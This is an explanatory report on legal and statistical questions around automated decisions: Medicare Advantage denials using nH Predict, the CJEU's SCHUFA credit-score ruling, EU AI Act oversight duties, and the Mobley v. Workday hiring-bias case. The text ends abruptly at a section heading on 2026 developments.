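Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers who always decide correctly reverse 90, a reversal rate of 90%. Two very different insurers could produce these numbers.

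| | Patients mostly appeal wrong denials | Patients appeal at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 150 | 900 |
| Wrong denials appealed | 90 | 90 |
| Correct denials | 850 | 100 |
| Correct denials appealed | 10 | 10 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all denials that are wrong | 15% | 90% |

In general, let q be the share of denials that are wrong, and let a and b be the shares of wrong and correct denials that patients appeal. Then

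reversal rate = qa/(qa + (1 − q)b)

This equals q only when a and b are equal. They probably aren't, since a patient who plainly can't walk has more reason to appeal, and more hope of winning, than one who can. But some of the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would have the opposite effect. The 100 appeals show only that at least 90 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The 900 denials that nobody appealed could all be correct or all be wrong, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

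nH Predict estimates a length of stay for every patient, including those who never receive a denial, so an error rate for denials would not be the tool's error rate. To measure the tool's errors, researchers would have to compare its estimates with how long patients needed care, and count estimates that were too long as well as too short.

Appeal results can be a misleading guide to how often insurers wrongly refuse care, because most refusals are never appealed. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found from federal data that patients and their doctors appealed about one in ten of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve care in advance in 2022. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services avoided this selection problem by drawing a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in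 one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that about 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

Both results can be right. If 13 of every 100 refusals are wrong, and patients appeal ten and win eight, then they are appealing about 60% of the wrong refusals and about 2% of the correct ones, assuming appeals succeed exactly when the refusal was wrong. Patients would need very good judgement to do that. More likely, insurers also reverse some refusals that the inspectors would have accepted, for instance because the doctor has sent in better records. Both sets of figures cover many kinds of care and many insurers, so neither gives a rate for nH Predict.

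Reversal rates for appeals about the end of nursing-home care can also mislead, because a patient can win most of them and still lose coverage. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth in 2022 and lost a third a few days later. His insurer stopped paying, although the reversal rate in his case was 67%. A former case manager told STAT that her supervisor had her request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could start another review.

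A lost appeal doesn't prove the denial was correct, either. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict projected a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly afterwards. She lost her first two appeals. By the time a judge ordered payment in full, the bill had reached almost $40,000.

Appeals against the early end of rehabilitation rose from roughly 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022 across all Medicare Advantage plans, according to Ross and Herman. Growing enrollment explains part of the increase, but the increase is large enough to suggest that something also changed in how insurers ended care. A high reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, which would mean having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

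### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who entered a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing-home care that July, and appeals on his behalf failed. He has since died, and his estate is suing with other patients and their families and estates.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* explains that the Medicare Act overrides state law on matters it regulates, which barred the claims under state statutes on unfair insurance practices. Two claims, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract, survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.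 The court does not need to interpret Medicare's rules to decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise.

This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. The plaintiffs have to show that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of the human reviewers it had promised. Proving the tool inaccurate is neither necessary nor sufficient. One of their measures of damages is the extra premium members paid for a review they allegedly never got.

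UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. On 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what its designers hoped to gain, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of the performance, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017, and of its internal AI review board's work. These records could show whether people lost their jobs for missing the 1% target.

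Under the order, UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's source code, rules and underlying data, because the judge was not persuaded that they are relevant to the claim that the company broke a promise about who decides. That is sensible for these claims, but the trial may never test the "90% error rate" as a result. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that they may have contributed to the increase, but the company also made other changes in those years.

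By October 2026 the court had not certified a class, so the case formally concerned only the named plaintiffs. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to move for class certification and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. On that timetable, the two sides would still have been filing arguments about the class in spring 2027. But on 1 September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the other deadlines. She also let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts may not second-guess a price a company has filed with its regulator. If it succeeds, this defence could defeat the claim for overpaid premiums.

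### Rules on algorithms and clinicians

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on each patient's circumstances. They may not rely on software that doesn't account for those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but that the "prediction alone" can't be the basis for ending care. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient before care ends.

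The requirement to assess patients individually predates the software. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge held that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that Medicare's contractors can't use unauthorised blanket rules to deny coverage. Medicare also covers skilled care that keeps a patient from getting worse, so a patient who has stopped improving may still qualify.

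The word "alone" gives insurers latitude, because a medical director who reads the prediction, glances at the file and signs has not relied on the prediction alone. To find out whether the reassessment was genuine, a regulator would have to look at how long physicians spend on each file, how often they depart from the projected date, and what happens to staff who ask for more days. The agency can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling new members, but the fines are usually too small to matter to them, and the agency rarely stops enrolment.

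Several states have passed their own laws. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to make such denials, and bars insurers from using software that bases its decisions solely on group data.

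These laws would stop an insurer from letting software issue denials by itself, which UnitedHealth says it never did. They do less to stop a physician from signing a denial prepared by a case manager under a 1% target, because the physician can still claim to have used independent judgement. They also mainly protect people with state-regulated insurance. Federal law leaves states little say over Medicare Advantage plans beyond licensing and solvency, so neither Arizona's law nor California's would have helped a patient in Walter's position.

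## Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

UnitedHealth says that physicians decide when to stop paying for care, whatever its software predicts. SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness, similarly argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients decided whom to lend to. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument for cases where the client relies heavily on the score.

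Lenders have to balance the risk of losing money and leaving borrowers with debts they can't repay against the risk of turning away people who would have repaid. Suppose a lender earns €500 on a loan that is repaid and loses €5,000 on one that isn't. Lending is then profitable on average only if the chance of repayment is above 5,000/5,500, or about 91%. The lender would refuse an applicant with a score of 86%, even though she would probably repay. If a wrong entry in her file had lowered her score from 92%, she would have been refused because of that error.

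### A refused loan in Germany

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which the legal scholar Nathan Genicot gives as 85.96% in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and described its methods in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which facts went into the score or how much each one counted.

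OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2014 that automated scoring only prepared data for a decision made by a person, and that the formulas were trade secrets.

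### How the Court applied Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

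Article 22 therefore applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, partly because a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) says that a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness can count as a decision. Software alone had produced the score, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

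The outcome of the case depends on which act counts as the decision. If it is the bank's refusal, one employee who reads the file may be enough to take it outside Article 22, but if it is the score, the employee's review comes too late to do so. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that companies had assumed a final human step would keep them outside the rule. She also says that a bank employee made the final decision about OQ, but the judgment doesn't mention such an employee.

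The Court also argued that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information. The bank might have owed it, but a bank generally doesn't know how an agency calculates its scores, so OQ could have asked both companies without learning why her score was 85.96%. The prohibition would not have covered the score either, however much it affected her.

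This is a good reason to want such a rule, though a weaker reason to think Article 22 already contained it. Legislators could have closed the gap differently, for instance by requiring lenders to get an explanation from the agency and pass it on. But the Court's reading has the practical advantage of placing the duty on the company that can explain the score.

### Evidence of strong reliance

The finding that banks almost always refuse low scorers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with low scores often have other problems that would lead a bank to refuse them anyway. For example, a bank might automatically refuse anyone whose income is too small for the repayments.

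| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers with too little income, all refused | 180 | 20 |
| Low scorers with enough income | 20 | 180 |
| Of those with enough income, refused | 1 | 161 |
| Share of all low scorers refused | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Suppose also that both banks refuse 5% of applicants who have enough income and a good score. Bank A also refuses 5% of low scorers with enough income, so the score makes no difference for these applicants, but Bank B refuses 89% of them. A court that looked only at the last row would conclude that both banks draw strongly on the score. To tell the banks apart, it would have to compare applicants who differ only in their scores, and only the banks have the records to do this.

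Written policies and contracts are worse evidence of how much lenders rely on a score. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, call the ruling's premise "questionable" because contracts with credit agencies typically tell lenders not to base a decision solely on the score. But a lender can obey that clause and still draw strongly on the score, which is all the Court required. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, mentions the same contracts but concedes that it is "not uncommon practice" for lenders to initially refuse applicants on a low score alone.

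### When the score is one of several inputs

Boardman and Lölfing, who advise companies at the law firm Bird & Bird, infer that a score falls outside Article 22 if the lender gives other factors significant weight. That seems to follow from the judgment, but we can't tell from the weights how often the score determines the result. Suppose a lender gives a weight of 0.4 to income, 0.3 to the applicant's record with the bank and 0.3 to the agency's score. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the lender grants a loan if the weighted total is at least 0.6.

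An applicant with 0.9 on both income and her record with the bank already has 0.63, so she gets the loan whatever her agency score. One with 0.4 on both reaches only 0.58 with a perfect agency score, so she gets no loan. An applicant with 0.7 on both has 0.49, and she gets the loan only if the agency gives her about 0.37 or more. The agency's score has the same weight for all three applicants but can change the result only for the third. The Court asked about a lender's general practice, so it is unclear whether the score is a decision about all three, none, or only the third.

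Genicot also points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does, yet an agency must tell people about automated decisions before it knows what every buyer will do. Those buyers may include landlords, employers and insurers. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses them. His approach would be easier to apply, but it would also bring scores that hardly affect anyone under a prohibition meant for significant decisions. A duty to explain every score, without the prohibition, would avoid that.

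The Centre for Information Policy Leadership notes that a lender can buy scores from several agencies, which it says significantly reduces the role of each. If a lender averages three agencies' scores and refuses everyone below a cut-off, it may not draw strongly on any single score, even though software determines the whole result. The refusal would then be the lender's own automated decision, but the lender would still lack the information to explain it.

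### Whether the lender escapes

The ruling does not release the lender from Article 22. Boardman and Lölfing describe the duty as falling on the agency "rather than just on the lender", and a bank whose software automatically refuses low scorers is also making an automated decision. The case is harder when a bank employee approves each refusal. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. An employee who reads the whole file and sometimes lends to low scorers probably takes the bank's refusals outside Article 22.

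The industry's main objection is that the ruling assigns responsibility to the wrong party. The centre argues that financial regulators hold lenders responsible for their lending and don't let them outsource that responsibility, and that agencies have built their business on the same assumption. This describes financial regulation fairly but doesn't conflict with the ruling, because a bank can answer to its regulator for a loan while the agency answers to OQ for the score.

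The centre also predicts that a broad reading would make lenders more cautious, slow their decisions and reduce access to credit, particularly for people who need it most. It worries about fraud checks, which score transactions within moments and often protect the customer. The concern about fraud is persuasive, since a human review of every suspicious payment might come after the money had gone. The prediction about credit assumes that lenders would lose access to good scores, but the ruling lets agencies keep producing them if an exception applies.

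Whether an exception applies is less certain. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and doubted that it was adequate, because it regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. If the provision is inadequate, SCHUFA has been breaking the prohibition. Boardman and Lölfing think one could instead argue that a score is necessary for the loan contract. They are more doubtful about consent, because someone who can't get a loan without agreeing has not agreed freely.

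### What an agency must explain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

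An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and a court-appointed expert said she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

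The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, even if its model was complicated. A complex formula alone or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

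Suppose an applicant scores 84 after losing 8 points for a missed payment and 4 for a recent move, and the lender's cut-off is 90. With these figures, she can work out that she would have reached the cut-off without the missed payment, with 92, but not without the move, with 88. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, she can contest it. But the agency may not know the lender's cut-off, and the lender may not know the points. She needs information from both to learn what would have got her the loan, which is a reason for the duty to fall on both.

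CK can't tell from this kind of explanation whether a recent move should lower anyone's score by 4 points. To judge that, somebody would have to examine how well moves predict unpaid debts across many borrowers, and decide whether it is fair to use them. CK could find out what had counted against her without seeing the formula, whereas Ruth, the lung patient, could read the whole formula and object to the weight given to distance.

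Under the ruling, an agency that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may have. The CJEU also held that Austria could not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. In Bovens's terms, the authority or court is a forum that can question the agency about what it keeps from the public.

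National courts and regulators have begun to hold companies liable for automated decisions. In March 2025 a regional court in Bamberg held that SCHUFA's scoring had breached Article 22 and awarded the claimant €1,000. That September, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. The company, which dealt directly with the applicants and was not a credit agency, had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit and then failed to explain the rejections adequately.

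### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under its version, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier to use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then justify automation simply by designing its business around it. Her organisation, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies would gain some certainty, since a person could in principle make almost any loan decision. They would still have to provide human intervention to anyone who asked.

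The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems less keen than the Commission to restructure Article 22. An early draft of the Council's position appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists many changes to the GDPR but none to this article.

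Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own position. It had not done so by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected negotiations to run into 2027. Until negotiations finish, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

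### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to assess people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. This classification avoids Genicot's problem because it doesn't depend on how strongly a particular lender relies on the score. But it applies only to software that counts as an "AI system", and it is arguable whether a simple statistical scorecard does.

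Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The design must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, known as automation bias. A provider might do this by showing how uncertain a score is, or by asking for the reviewer's opinion before revealing the score.

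Article 26 covers deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and tell people that they are using it to make or assist decisions about them. A deployer or provider that neglects its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies it is whichever is lower.)

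Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help? |
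|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including an agency whose score lenders draw strongly on | Only if the score itself counts as the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Yes |

These rules of the AI Act apply even when a decision isn't solely automated, so a bank can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on it. The EU's rules on platform work take the same approach, providing for human review of decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*).

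However, Article 86 may recreate the gap that the CJEU closed. If SCHUFA runs the model on its own computers and sells only the result, SCHUFA is arguably both provider and deployer, and the bank has only bought a score. OQ might then have no Article 86 claim against the bank, and SCHUFA could again say that it had made no decision about her loan. A court would probably use the reasoning from the SCHUFA case, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

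The main duties of providers and deployers were due to apply from August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed them. The new dates, which match the draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the delay doesn't obviously cover, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules for classifying those systems are in the postponed chapter, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

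### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them depend on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence mostly shows people can't. People defer to wrong advice, and when they override a system they often make the result worse.

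Green argues that a rule that doesn't work is worse than openly having no protection. An agency can adopt a system too unreliable to run alone by promising that a human will check it, and the promise reassures courts and the public. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who approved the output, even though that person had little chance of catching the error. NaviHealth's case managers were in a similar position, because they had to meet targets based on what was supposed to be a guide.

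Article 22 is particularly open to this criticism. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the article, so companies have a reason to add one even if the reviewer achieves nothing. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that incentive when a company buys scores from an outside agency, but not when a bank calculates its own scores and has an employee make the final decision.

The AI Act is less dependent on human oversight alone, because it also imposes duties on data quality, accuracy and risk management. It places the legal duties on the provider and deployer, not on the individual overseer, though an employer could still blame a reviewer internally. Overseers who are aware of automation bias may still be influenced by it, and the Act doesn't expressly require a provider to show by experiment that they catch the system's errors.

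The evidence from Allegheny County counts against the strongest version of Green's claim. Staff there partly made up for wrong scores, but they had the records, the time and the freedom to disagree. Article 26 requires similar conditions (competence, authority and support) but doesn't mention time.

Some errors also can't be caught in advance by any approval process. The county discovered the fault in its database queries only after the launch, and no test of nH Predict's average accuracy would have revealed that Frances Walter couldn't dress herself. Someone has to look at the individual case and have the power to depart from the prediction. This is consistent with Green's argument, which shows that having such a person shouldn't make an otherwise unacceptable system acceptable.

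He proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the case. An agency with a system like Allegheny's could test its oversight by giving staff some deliberately wrong scores in practice cases and counting how many they catch. The proposal fits private lending less well, because no elected body approves a bank's choice of scoring model. A financial regulator could demand the same evidence, but it would need to look beyond the bank's losses. When a bank refuses people who would have repaid, it loses only the profit it would have made on them.

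## Ranking job applicants: Mobley v. Workday and experiments on reviewers

Employers with hundreds of applications per vacancy want to read fewer without missing the best people, while applicants want fair consideration, which is harder to give if nobody reads their applications. An employer that rejects a suitable applicant rarely finds out, because it hires someone else and can't observe how the rejected person would have done.

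### From 1,000 applicants to 50

Screening software typically starts by removing applicants who don't meet a mandatory requirement, such as having a licence. It gives the rest a matching score for how well they fit the job, ranks them, and passes on those above a cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job, 400 fail a mandatory requirement, and a recruiter sees the top 50 of the other 600. The recruiter can ignore the ranking and hire any of those 50, but the software has already made 950 of the 999 rejections.

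A small bias in the scores can greatly change who makes the list. Suppose half of the 600 applicants are over 40 and the two age groups are equally good, but the software marks down everyone over 40 by 0.3 of a standard deviation. The two groups' scores would still mostly overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 50 will contain about 32 younger applicants and 18 older ones.

The outcome depends on how much the recruiter knows. A recruiter who always hires the top-ranked person will choose an older applicant about 28% of the time, and one who picks at random from the 50 will do so 36% of the time. But a recruiter who can tell which of the 50 is really the best will choose an older applicant half the time, because the best older applicants make the list despite the markdown. A good recruiter can therefore undo much of this bias if she has her own accurate information about all 50.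 This example assumes that the markdown is the software's only error. Real scores contain other errors, which keep some of the best applicants off the list.

### Where people still decide

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) modelled how a municipality might add an AI tool to its recruitment. In the existing process for senior jobs, recruiters and the hiring manager separately scored applicants on a four-grade scale, then met to agree on a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed, and the hiring manager made the final choice. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers with rules and language models, and ranks the applicants. It doesn't use CVs in the scoring.

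| Use of the tool | What the tool does | Whom people consider for the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Takes applications and checks mandatory requirements | Everyone who meets the requirements |
| Assessment | Also scores and ranks applicants | Everyone who meets the requirements, starting from the ranking |
| Full | Also applies a cut-off | Nobody, because the cut-off replaces the meeting |

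When the tool is fully used, people interview only the applicants above the cut-off, and no human sees the rest. The middle version keeps the meeting, but attendees no longer form their own opinions beforehand by scoring the applicants. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it requires going through each applicant's detailed scores. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage automation bias, which is plausible, particularly with 600 applicants to discuss. But they modelled the process before the municipality integrated the tool and did not measure anyone's decisions.

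The tool is identical in all three versions, so testing it alone can't show how much of the decision will depend on it. An auditor would have to know what the municipality does with the ranking.

The provider sends a minority of applicants to human evaluators, but neither the applicants nor the recruiter can tell from the results which ones. According to Brännström and colleagues, a human evaluator takes earlier answers into account when scoring later ones, while the software scores each answer separately. Two applicants with the same total may therefore have been assessed differently.

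The old process also had weak accountability, since nobody formally recorded the reasons for the shortlist. The tool gives the recruiter a score for each question, so it could make a rejection easier to reconstruct, even though fewer people are involved in the decision.

### Mobley's claims

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. By his account, which US District Judge Rita Lin (2024) set out in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and every application failed. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose qualifications allegedly matched those for the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He submitted another, to Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

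Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data, and that personality tests on the platform screen out people with depression and anxiety. His main legal theory is *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it. He has to identify the practice, show the disparity, and show that the practice caused it.

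Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that the federal laws Mobley relied on, which mainly regulate employers and employment agencies, did not cover it. Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it alleged too little, but let Mobley file another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### The vendor as the employers' agent

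In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency on the facts alleged, because an agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, and that rejecting applicants is such a function. She treated rejection by software the same as rejection by a person reading CVs.

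She did not extend this to every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

The distinction is clear in the spreadsheet example but could be hard to draw in intermediate cases. An employer that sets its own weights for experience and qualifications has made the value judgements itself, even if a vendor's software calculates the scores. If the software learns from past records what a good applicant looks like, the vendor has made more of those judgements. Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor seems less likely to be liable the more of the ranking it leaves to the employer. That may be a good incentive, but it could also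 lead vendors to offer settings that few employers change.

Lin also gave a practical reason for holding agents liable. A vendor could knowingly sell a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. Like the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, Lin read an existing law broadly to close a gap in responsibility.

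Her example is persuasive for intentional discrimination, but she dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims because he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. The gap is smaller for disparate impact, which requires no intent, so an applicant could sue the employer for using the tool. But without a claim against Workday, the one company involved in all his applications, Mobley would have to sue more than 100 employers separately, and each might have too few applicants to reveal a pattern.

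Workday objected that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, not the agents themselves. It cited an appeals court decision that individual supervisors can't be liable under these statutes. Lin found that Workday had raised the point too late, and she also rejected it on the merits. The appeals court had wanted to protect people with limited resources and had noted that employers closely control their supervisors, but neither reason seemed to apply to Workday.

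### Allegations and findings

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin therefore decided what would follow if Mobley's allegations about the software were true, without deciding whether they were.

| Question | Position after the 2024 ruling |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, if employers have delegated a hiring function to it |
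| Did employers delegate such a function to Workday? | Plausibly alleged, not proved |
| Do Workday's tools disadvantage older, Black or disabled applicants? | Plausibly alleged, not proved |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Claim dismissed |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed |

Mobley's 100 rejections were enough for his case to proceed, but they would be weak evidence at trial. If every application had a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 would be rejected every time, even without discrimination. If the chance were 5%, only 0.6% would. The strength of the evidence depends on how often comparable applicants succeed, which Mobley can't know from his own rejections. The people most likely to sue are also those with the worst records of rejection. A fair test would compare the scores and results of many older and younger applicants with similar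 qualifications, using data that Workday and its customers hold.

The rejection came in the middle of the night, which suggests that software sent it, but a simple rule about mandatory requirements could have produced it just as quickly. Under Lin's spreadsheet example, Workday would not be liable for applying a rule that the employer chose.

### Applicants over 40

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a *collective action*, which people in a similar position must opt in to join, unlike a typical class action. The collective action covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

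Workday argued that nobody fit this description, because it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. But it had told the court about a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which uses AI to compare the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement. The employer sees a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" could count as denying a recommendation, even if the software never rejected anyone by itself. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" could count too.

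Workday also pointed out that employers can switch off its AI features or ignore them. Employers that switch them off are outside the case. For the rest, Lin held that the applicants could proceed together however much weight each employer gave the recommendations, because all the applicants allegedly had to compete on unequal terms. This is more favourable to applicants than the SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score counts as a decision only if the lender draws strongly on it. But Lin was deciding only who could join the case. To win, the plaintiffs must still prove that the recommendations caused a disparity, which will be harder if many employers ignored them.

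Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join the collective. Lin replied that the number would be smaller once the collective's definition was applied, and that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. Her order did not decide whether the allegations are true. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test as a "low bar", and Workday can ask her to break up the collective after more evidence is in.

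In July 2025 Lin added applicants screened by the AI features of HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. That December she approved a plan for notifying potential members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### The case in 2026

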